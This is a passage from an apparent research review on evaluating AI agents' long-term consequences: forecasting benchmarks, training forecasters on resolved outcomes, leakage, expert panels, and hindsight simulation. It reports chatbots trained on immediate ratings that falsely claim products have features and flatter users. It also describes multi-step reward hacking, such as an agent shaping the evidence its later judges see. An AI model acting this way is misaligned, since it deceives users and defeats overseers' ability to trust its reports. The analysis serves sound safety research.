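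Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, compared with 20.03 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by the summer, which could easily be chance. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

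These results cover much shorter periods than the funder needs. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects forecasts on the data series at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. But the first forecasts date from July 2024, so none of the three-year ones will come due before July 2027. The newest systems have much shorter records, since they can enter the main ranking 50 days after submission. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also criticizes the short horizons, though the firm sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the question. It also points out that the superforecasters answered only once, in 2024, and that the ranking relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions.

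An overseer also needs to know what an action would change, and most of these questions don't test that. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that current systems were probably still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

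Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead about cause and effect. For example, a recession may help the opposition win and then continue after the election. A crash would then be more likely if the opposition won, even though its policies did no harm. Funders can't go back and test a different way of spending their money, but researchers at the institute plan to study the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

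### Practising on the past

If a language model's training data ends at a certain date, researchers can train it to forecast later events whose outcomes they already know. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this idea in *Future-as-Label*. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) follows the same approach. One of its example questions is whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026.

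1. The trainers choose a cutoff date t, here 15 January 2026, and show the model only articles published by then.
2. The model reasons about the question and states a probability, p. It makes several separate attempts.
3. Another language model, which training never changes, reads articles published after t and decides whether the event happened. It does not see the forecasts.
4. Each attempt earns a reward that depends on p and the outcome. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the attempts that beat the average for that question.

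In Turtel and colleagues' version, the reward is the log score,

R = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0, for being certain and right. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters maximise their expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Someone who says 0.7 will score −0.61 on average, while saying 0.5 scores −0.69 and saying 0.9 scores −0.76. Overconfidence can therefore cost more than admitting to knowing nothing.

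The Brier score is also proper, but many reasonable-looking rewards are not. Suppose the reward were the probability given to whatever happened. A forecaster who believed an event had a 0.7 chance would expect an average reward of 0.58 for saying 0.7 and 0.70 for claiming to be certain. Training on that reward would produce a model that exaggerates its confidence.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions. In training, the model made forecasts from dates between July 2024 and January 2025 about events days to several weeks ahead. The table shows results on 293 later questions that people had written for Metaculus. The calibration error is calculated by sorting forecasts into ten bands by stated probability and averaging the gap in each band between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

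| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven attempts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training helped more than averaging over extra attempts or using a much larger model. Averaging is a simple form of amplification, and here it left the model as overconfident as before.

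Much of the gain may have come from learning how confident to be. The untrained model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. Shifting the forecasts in each band by that band's average error would have lowered the score by at least 0.218², or about 0.047, bringing it to 0.20 without any new insight into the events. Experience seems to have helped human forecasters in the same way, by making them less overconfident.

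### Noisy answers and evidence worth finding

A single outcome is a noisy training signal, because an event forecast at 0.7 fails to happen three times in ten even when the forecast is exactly right. Suppose the true chance is always 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.5. The expected difference in their Brier scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 resolved questions. A trainer with thousands of questions about next month has enough data to tell the two forecasters apart this reliably, but a few dozen finished research programmes are too few.

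*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested the effect of this noise using school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, so a problem with the answer 40, for example, counted as "yes" with 40% probability and "no" otherwise. Levy then trained a small model only on these random results. In one run, the model learned almost as well as if it had seen the real answers. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format.

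Levy therefore trained on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a probability of about 70%, which is a much less noisy target than a yes-or-no outcome. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But this result shows agreement with the market, and there is no actively traded market for questions such as whether a finding about cells will lead to a treatment in 2066.

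A forecaster must also decide what to read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for its own evidence during training, with filters to remove anything published after each question's cutoff. Training on more than 2,100 resolved market questions improved calibration by 30–40%, while searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The lead is too small to mean much, but the result suggests that a model can learn from outcomes how to gather evidence as well as how to weigh it. An overseer could use that skill on the cancer programme even if the final probability remained unreliable.

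### Waiting for real outcomes

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on events that had not happened yet, so no answers could leak. At eight each evening, their system issues 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The agent searches the web and gives a probability, and the system saves its searches, reasoning and forecast. Half an hour after the next evening's questions go out, the system looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the saved records, and replays those records to update the model.

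The reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − y)². Han and colleagues trained three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The trained agents also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not trained on, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. However, the agents could read prediction market odds, so they may partly have learned to look up other people's forecasts.

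The delay was only a day. Han and colleagues drop any question that has no answer by the scheduled time, and they say that using slower feedback is an open problem. A system could easily store a record for ten years, but by then the model that made the forecast would be obsolete, and its successor would have to learn from reasoning quite unlike its own. The question and a dated copy of the evidence would stay useful for longer, because a later model could make a new forecast from them. A funder could start archiving proposals and pilot data in this form now, though the archive would not help train forecasters on ten-year outcomes until 2036.

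### Where would ten-year answers come from?

Both training projects kept only questions with clear answers. Without such filters, the forecasting model would learn from many wrong answers. Turtel and colleagues discarded events that the resolving model could not settle with high confidence. Han and colleagues removed questions that public evidence couldn't settle objectively, but over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the remaining questions still had no answer that could be retrieved on time.

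But the filters also remove questions about outcomes that are hard to measure, so the model gets no practice on them. It could become well calibrated about whether a laboratory will publish by June but remain badly biased about whether the laboratory's work will improve medicine. Its test scores would not show this bias if the tests left out the same questions.

The available training data is also limited by how much time has passed. By December 2026, ten-year outcomes will exist only for actions taken by December 2016, and forty-year outcomes only for those taken by 1986, before today's AI agents existed. A forecaster could learn from old grants how programmes designed by people tend to turn out, but agents may propose programmes that no person would have proposed, especially if training rewards them for finding whatever the forecaster rates highly. Training on short forecasts would avoid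 the wait, but it is an open question whether that skill would carry over to long ones, much like the question that divided Ngo and Christiano.

The model must also practise on outcomes it doesn't already know. Turtel and colleagues therefore used only events that resolved after Qwen's training data ended. By late 2026, a model whose training data end in early 2025 can only practise forecasting outcomes less than two years ahead.

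Ignoring this limit leads to leakage, in which information from after the cutoff reaches the forecaster. Suppose a trainer asks a modern language model to imagine it is 1988 and forecast whether encainide will save heart patients by suppressing irregular beats. The model has almost certainly read that the drug increased deaths. Training would reward it for remembering the CAST results, and the confidence it learned would be unjustified on questions whose answers it hadn't read. Filtering the articles in the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the information is in the model's parameters.

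*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) describes a way to measure such leakage in financial forecasting. Researchers repeat the same historical forecast with versions of a model whose training data end in different years. They keep the rest of the procedure fixed, so any change in the forecast comes from the difference in training.

Leakage can also come from web searches that return pages published after the cutoff, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes in discussing earlier work. The choice of questions can leak outcomes too. Someone in 2026 choosing research programmes from 2016 will think of the famous ones first, and a model trained on those questions could learn that obscure proposals about cells usually lead to breakthroughs. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by generating each question only from information available before the cutoff. A funder could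 do something similar by sampling from a complete register of old grants.

A cleaner solution is to train language models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of these models, including one with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. A trainer could take the 2016 version and train it on outcomes up to 2026. But the models in another listed family, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, are the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They would be poor at the long reasoning that Turtel and colleagues trained.

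The shortage of text is worse for earlier cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before its cutoff. Its developers gathered 54 billion tokens (word fragments), mostly from computer transcriptions of scanned documents. A model like this could be trained to forecast outcomes a century away. But it would have no knowledge of DNA, so its record on questions from 1913 would be little evidence of its ability in cell biology.

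Even perfect historical data describe a world that has since changed. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites findings that language models do worse on text written after their training period, that making them larger does not fix this, and that further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI solved one in November. If AI also speeds up biology, the record of how often findings from the 1980s became treatments could make the cancer programme look much less promising than it is.

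### Learning from next year's forecast

Instead of waiting forty years, the funder could train each year's forecast to match the next year's. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning and a form of bootstrapping, in which a system learns partly from its own later estimates. Let p_t be the forecast made in year t. After a year, the trainer updates it by

p_t ← p_t + α(p_{t+1} − p_t),

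where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. In the last year, the real outcome y takes the place of p_{t+1}.

The method works because an ideal forecaster never expects to change their mind in a particular direction. If I_t is the information available in year t, then

E[U | I_t] = E[ E[U | I_{t+1}] | I_t ].

In the earlier pilot example, a good result raises the forecast from 0.70 to 0.90 and a bad one lowers it to 0.37. The good result has a probability of 0.62 and the bad one 0.38, so the later forecasts average 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.70. A forecaster could therefore learn the right initial forecast from a set of such projects after one year, if the later forecasts are correct.

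*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that both language models and prediction markets generally became more accurate as an event approached. Some language models beat the market when the event was still far off, but the market absorbed late news faster. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using a later market price as the training target when the outcome is still unknown, or the model's own later forecast when no market exists. The model can learn from its later forecast because that forecast reflects events that happened after the earlier one. According to the paper, these later forecasts may be too noisy to use if the model isn't accurate enough.

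ForecastBench already uses later opinion to score forecasts. Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues compare the forecast with the crowd's forecast from the previous day. This can reward copying, since the best guess at tomorrow's price is usually close to today's. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that when GPT-4.5 could see the market's forecasts, its own had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Training on later prices would encourage copying unless the trainer hid the current prices.

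### How small errors build up

Successive forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a forecaster gives the cancer programme a 0.9 chance of success every year, the difference p_{t+1} − p_t is always zero, so training on that difference corrects nothing until the outcome arrives. The real outcome then has to correct the last forecast, and that correction has to pass back through each earlier forecast.

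Errors also accumulate as they pass back through the links. Suppose that each year's forecast ends up 0.02 higher, on average, than its target. The forecast made one year before the outcome is then 0.02 too high. The one made a year earlier is trained on that forecast, so it is 0.04 too high. After ten links the first forecast is 0.2 too high, and a programme with a 0.3 chance of success appears to have a 0.5 chance.

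Missing records could produce exactly this error. Suppose 30% of programmes succeed within ten years. Each year, 5% of those still running close without success, and their records disappear. After ten years about 60% of the programmes remain, and half of these succeed. A forecaster trained only on programmes that survived to the following year would learn to give new ones a 50% chance of success instead of 30%. Each link looks harmless because it leaves out only 5% of programmes, far less than the third of questions that Han and colleagues had to drop.

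Training on final outcomes can limit the error that builds up along the chain. Suppose some training cases are old enough for their outcomes to be known, so the forecaster learns from a mixture of final outcomes and next year's forecasts. If every link still adds 0.02 of error, the error in the first forecast is as follows.

| Share of training targets that are real final outcomes | Error in the first forecast after ten links |
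|---|---|
| None, except in the last year | 0.20 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.02 |

When half the training targets are real outcomes, each link in the chain passes back only half of the error it inherits, so the total error levels off. The final outcomes must include those of programmes that closed, since using only programmes that stayed open would give 0.5 again. They must also come from cases that resemble the new ones, but the oldest programmes resemble them least.

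Final outcomes are useful for checking the chain as well as for training. In the pilot example, forecasts move so much in a year that the trainer would need nearly 700 projects to notice a bias of 0.02 in a single link. About twenty finished programmes would be enough to reveal a bias of 0.2 in the first forecast, if their outcomes were independent. A funder with only a few dozen complete histories could therefore use them to test a forecaster that had learned mostly from yearly updates, though for forty-year programmes this would require records from the 1980s.

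### Predicting a later panel's verdict

Sometimes no measurement will settle the question. In 2066, the databases may show how many cancer patients survive, but not how much of the improvement is due to one programme. The funder could instead promise that a panel of experts will judge the programme in ten years, using all the evidence available by then, and train the forecaster to predict the panel's verdict. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* notes that a later forecast can serve as a target even when nobody has precisely defined the outcome. A later verdict has the same advantage, so the funder could keep questions that are hard to measure.

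The later date is essential because it provides new evidence. Turtel and colleagues contrast their approach with the common practice of having one language model grade another's answers. A grader that sees the same information as the forecaster can only offer another interpretation of it and may pass on its own biases. By 2036, the panel would know whether other laboratories had built on the findings and whether the mechanism also worked in human tissue. The overseer can only forecast these outcomes today.

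To see what the forecaster would learn, let J be the panel's verdict and U the programme's true value on the same scale. The best forecast of the verdict is

E[J | I] = E[U | I] + E[J − U | I].

The last term is the part of the panel's error that someone could predict today. If panels are unpredictably too generous or too harsh, the errors average out, although the forecaster needs more cases to learn from. But if panels reliably give an extra 0.1 to programmes run by famous scientists, the forecaster will learn to do the same.

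The panel's design should therefore remove predictable errors, even if this adds some random ones. The funder could hide the scientists' names and the original forecast from the panel, just as Turtel and colleagues hid the forecasts from the resolving model. The funder could also ask separate panels to judge the same programme, to see how much the verdict depends on who sits on the panel. Comparing their verdicts would not expose a prejudice that all the panels share, though an even later panel might expose it if it had evidence that contradicted them.

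Panels could also help with the shortage of old outcomes. Experts meeting in 2026 can judge programmes that began in 1986 or 2016, including those whose benefits nobody measured at the time. The funder would then have verdicts on forty-year outcomes within months. The forecaster would still need protection from leakage, and the experts would have to judge a random sample of old programmes, most of them forgotten, rather than the ones they had heard of.

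Better information still leaves some guesswork. The 2036 panel would have to forecast the remaining thirty years of the cancer programme, and every panel, however late, has to estimate what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. An agent that knew about the panel might also try to impress it, which is a risk whenever results determine rewards.

Panels are also slow. A panel that spent one working day on each case would need about twenty years to judge as many cases as Turtel and colleagues used. A panel of AI systems could work much faster, but if the panel and the forecaster come from the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes. The forecaster would then predict the panel's errors especially well, and its high score would look like evidence that it understood cancer research.

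## Does it help to show evaluators simulated consequences?

Waiting ten years would let a panel see what a programme achieved, but the agent needs a score this month. Another approach is to simulate an action's consequences and show them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The evaluator can then concentrate on judging how good the result is, without having to predict it. Researchers have tested this mainly on chatbots that give advice, because a chatbot can easily influence what its users expect to happen.

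### Why immediate ratings reward false hope

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will probably end. When they rate advice, the advice itself affects what they imagine. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. If the chatbot says the cheapest one does, the customer leaves happy and gives a high rating, whether or not the claim is true.

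*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a chatbot on ratings of immediate satisfaction can teach it to mislead its users. The same group measured the effect in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) by controlling what a small language model could see about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. Before training, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where this information was missing and 11.8% of cases where the product lacked the feature. After training on immediate satisfaction, it made the claim in 84.5% and 67.9% of these cases, respectively. The model's answers to direct questions suggested that it could still tell what was true but had largely stopped reporting it.

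*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a related problem in chatbots with real users. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured flattery. The developers therefore decided not to use its predictions directly as a reward.

### Rating after the result

Liang and colleagues call their remedy Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

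1. A user talks to the adviser and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A simulator, or world model, generates the result of that decision, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The evaluator looks at both the conversation and the simulated result, then gives a rating or picks the better of two such cases.
4. Training makes the adviser more likely to give advice that the evaluator rated highly.

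To explain why this should help, Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the user's state of mind afterwards, including what the user now believes. Let s be the true state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K resolution. Let EU(s, z) be how well things will go on average for a user who acts on z when the world is in state s. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the user's belief about s,

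hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the simulator's belief about s.

The user's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the user buys. The foresight value also depends on how likely each state of the world seems to the user, so an adviser can raise it just by making the user more optimistic. This doesn't work with the hindsight value if the simulator is never given the conversation.

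Suppose a cheap television has a 0.3 chance of having 8K resolution, and its listing leaves out the resolution. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, while leaving the shop is worth 0. A customer who believes the chance is 0.3 expects −0.4 from buying, so they leave. If the chatbot raises that belief to 0.9, the customer expects 0.8 and buys.

| What the chatbot says | Customer's belief | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
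|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listing doesn't specify the resolution | 0.3 | Leave | 0 | 0 |
| The television has 8K | 0.9 | Buy | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Training on hindsight penalises the false assurance that training on foresight rewards. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the adviser can't distort it, but they are only partly right. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 0.4, the false assurance would score −0.2 and training would still discourage it. But at 0.6 it would score 0.2, and training would encourage the chatbot to recommend the television. The chatbot couldn't change the estimate, but it could learn which products the simulator overrates.

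### Experiments with shoppers and diners

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The adviser could see a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the user had to ask about them. The advisers were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users and evaluators and simulated the results. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

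With partial hindsight, the evaluator got limited information about the result, such as whether the chosen product met the user's requirement. With full ("oracle") hindsight, the evaluator saw all the available information. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

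The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter shopping adviser, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. In the last row, the adviser's own model simulated the consequences.

| Feedback during training | Simulator | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | The adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

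The small model's simulations were less accurate but still turned a large loss into a gain. This matters for an overseer who has no better simulator than the system being trained. But the protection would fail if training on the ratings also changed the simulator, because the model would be rewarded for making its simulations more favorable.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of the 8-billion-parameter shopping adviser, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each person had one requirement for a product, asked the adviser about the options, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. Returns counted as regret.

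| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two advisers received about the same first ratings, but people who used the one trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The first ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the other adviser, presumably because people could trust what it told them.

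These people tested the finished advisers but did not supply the training feedback. To check the simulated evaluator, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten shopping scenarios, and the model matched the majority every time. Predicting individuals can be much harder, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a different task, a simulated evaluator matched people's choices only 61.6% of the time. Shoppers with one stated requirement have little to disagree about, but two funders could easily disagree about the value of an expensive treatment that helps a few patients.

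The benefits of hindsight training extended beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues gave a shopping adviser several standard tests of truthfulness without further training. On one set of tests for invented facts, hindsight training raised its average accuracy from 44% to 50%, while training on immediate feedback left it at 43%. On another test's questions, hindsight training barely changed accuracy, from 57% to 58%, while immediate feedback lowered it to 50%. The model trained with hindsight seems to have learned something general about honesty, though these tests don't measure whether it gives good advice about the distant future.

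The adviser could still mislead people about options they didn't choose. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser trained on partial hindsight recommended one for $950 and claimed it was the only suitable option, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer got adjustable racks and, with only partial hindsight, would never learn about the cheaper model. A funder who saw only the simulated results of the cancer programme would not learn what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. A simulator can also generate results for the alternatives, which can't be observed in reality, but the funder has to ask for them.

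### A protected forecast is still a forecast

A simulator works from information available today, so even a detailed account of 2066 leaves the irreducible uncertainty in place. Simulation helps because the advice cannot change the evaluator's forecast. An overseer could get much of the same benefit by asking an independent forecaster for a probability, but a simulation also gives the evaluator a concrete outcome to value, such as a cancer treatment that works but that few hospitals can afford.

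In the shopping experiments, this forecast was unusually easy. The features were already in a table when the customer asked, so a simulator only had to report whether the chosen television had 8K resolution. Participants learned the result within a session that typically lasted about five minutes. Checking the chatbot's claims against the table would also have exposed most of its lies. The experiments are good evidence that protecting the rating from persuasion makes an adviser more honest, but they don't show that anyone can simulate results that take decades. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for longer chains of cause and effect.

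The simulator would also be harder to protect from the agent's influence. A television's features don't depend on what the chatbot says about them, but the agent wrote the proposal for the cancer programme. If the simulator reads the proposal, an exaggerated account of the pilot results could make the simulated future look better. The overseer could instead supply the budget, the methods and the laboratory's own records, but this might leave out something true and important that only the agent has noticed. To include the agent's claims, the overseer would have to check them first, and some would be too difficult to check.

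Like any forecaster, even a simulator that never sees the proposal will make mistakes that the agent can learn to exploit. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) similarly warns that the accuracy of its model, which predicted users' reactions correctly 75% of the time, may change once developers optimise answers against it, because those answers may differ from the ones it learned on.

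Simulating further ahead helps in one way and hurts in another. Suppose the value in each year lies between r_min and r_max, and each year counts γ times as much as the year before. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N years changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.97, the years after the tenth could account for up to 72% of the largest possible difference, and the years after the fortieth for up to 29%. The proof supports showing evaluators a long stretch of consequences, but it assumes that they see what really happens, while a simulator makes errors that may grow with every simulated year. An overseer who extends the simulation from ten years to forty leaves out less, but has to rely on predictions of events that are harder to predict.

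### Judging a lucky decision

Showing the evaluator a single result can also make the rating worse. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

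Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias anyway. The original experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, someone chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if it paid off and −6.5 if it didn't. They also rated taking the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). So while showing evaluators what would have happened under other options may expose a misleading adviser, as in the dishwasher example, it also gives outcome bias another way to affect the rating.

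Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, which is especially useful if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive the judge. If the cancer programme failed because of a flaw that the agent had hidden, the real failure might lead the overseer to discover it. A simulated result couldn't reveal the flaw unless the simulator already had evidence of it. However, rewarding an agent for real results can also encourage it to manipulate what the overseer eventually sees.

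When the evaluator already knows the odds, averaging over many simulated results removes the effect of luck. Suppose a simulator runs the heart operation thousands of times and the patient survives in 92% of runs. With the students' ratings, the average score is 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × (−0.05) = 0.78. The decision gets a score very close to this regardless of how the next real operation turns out. Liang and colleagues average across many training conversations, so one lucky result has little effect if similar cases are common.

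Evaluators need many simulated runs to compare programmes that rarely succeed. Suppose programme A has a 5% chance of leading to a treatment and programme B has a 2% chance. An evaluator who sees ten simulated futures for A has a 60% chance of seeing no treatment at all. A screening campaign, by contrast, may show modest benefits in nearly every run. An evaluator who looks at only a few futures could easily favour the campaign for that reason, even if A were better on average, which would be a measurability bias. To tell A from B, the evaluator would need about 300 runs of each, enough for the expected gap in success rates to be twice its standard error. A simulator might do this in a day, but more runs would only bring the average closer to the simulator's own forecast, which may be wrong.

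Averaging also fails to correct an evaluator who overreacts to bad results. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. A project with a 0.7 chance of success is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If an evaluator rates each success at 1 but each failure at −3, the average rating is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which makes doing nothing look better. One possible remedy is to show the evaluator all the simulated futures together and ask for a single judgment of the decision. The evaluator would then see each failure alongside the successes that the same decision could have produced.

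### Tests with longer horizons and real events

Since the shopping experiments, the simulations have advanced more than the evidence that they help. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model trace the possible consequences of a chatbot's advice over days, months or years. Each simulated event could lead to further events, and the model estimated how likely and how serious each one was. It then described how groups such as small business owners might react, and the chatbot used this feedback to revise its advice. The researchers also trained a model on the revised answers.

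The method improved results by more than 20% on a new set of 100 prompts that looked harmless but could lead to indirect harm. It also did well on existing safety tests. But Sun and colleagues didn't check whether any of the simulated events later happened, so the improvement may come from prompting the model to think about risks rather than from predicting them accurately. Their simulation also starts from the chatbot's answer, so it lacks the separation between advice and simulator that Liang and colleagues' argument depends on.

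Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, collected 50 past decisions about changes to products and policies and asked language models to choose among five verdicts, such as releasing the change or delaying it. They compared the answers with what had happened. In one condition, the models saw only the title of the decision, and in the other they also saw a simulation in which artificial members of the public discussed the change.

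| Model | Correct with title only | Correct with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 80% |

The average gain was 5.5 percentage points, just below the 6 points that Khedar and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for success. Most of it came from GPT-5.2, which did worst without the simulation. Even that gain may not be due to simulating reactions. The simulator built its artificial public from documents about the change, so its output could have included facts that the title left out. Claude Opus 4.8's training data may also have included the outcomes of some of these public episodes, which would leave the simulation little to add.

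In 16 cases for which Khedar and colleagues could find real reactions from the time, the simulated public raised between 67% and 90% of people's actual concerns, depending on which model scored them. But it is harder to predict whether a concern will decide the outcome. When language models ran the full system, including several stages of simulation, they recommended measures to limit harm in 62% to 80% of cases, although this was the correct verdict in only 20%. A funder who used a simulator with a similar tendency might see many plausible objections to the cancer programme and conclude that it was likely to fail.

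In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied real hindsight instead of simulated hindsight. They asked eight people to rate chatbot answers during ordinary use, and again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force.

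This suggests that immediate ratings can also be too generous outside the laboratory, but the study was very small, most of the conversations were about homework, and trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly. Two days was long enough to check a workplace policy, but a chatbot's career advice could take years to prove right or wrong.

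## When does rewarding observed outcomes make an overseer easier to fool?

An agent that runs a research programme for ten years has much more influence over the evidence by which people later judge it than a shopping chatbot, which can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. Suppose the funder promises to reward the agent behind the cancer programme according to the verdict of a panel in 2036. The agent could earn a good verdict by doing good research, or by deciding in the first year to record only measurements that tend to look favourable and then reporting excellent progress on them. The panel would know far more than today's overseer, but the agent would have helped to choose the panel's evidence.

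*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high total reward through a strategy its designers would not want, and the strategy needs at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough, such as a flattering reply that a user rates highly. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method that removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking even when the overseer can't detect it, but the method requires the overseer to go back to forecasting.

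### One step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose each action to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A high reward at the end strengthens every earlier action that helped to bring it about. If one of those actions corrupted the final evaluation, training strengthens that too.

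MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It drops all the later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in their place, so the agent maximises

r₀ + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is how useful the overseer expects action a, taken in situation s, to be for everything that follows. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer can reward the steps that begin them. But it learns only the plans whose steps look promising to the overseer. The forecast can be elaborate, and a team could spend weeks on it. What the overseer must not do is observe what the action led to and base the approval on that.

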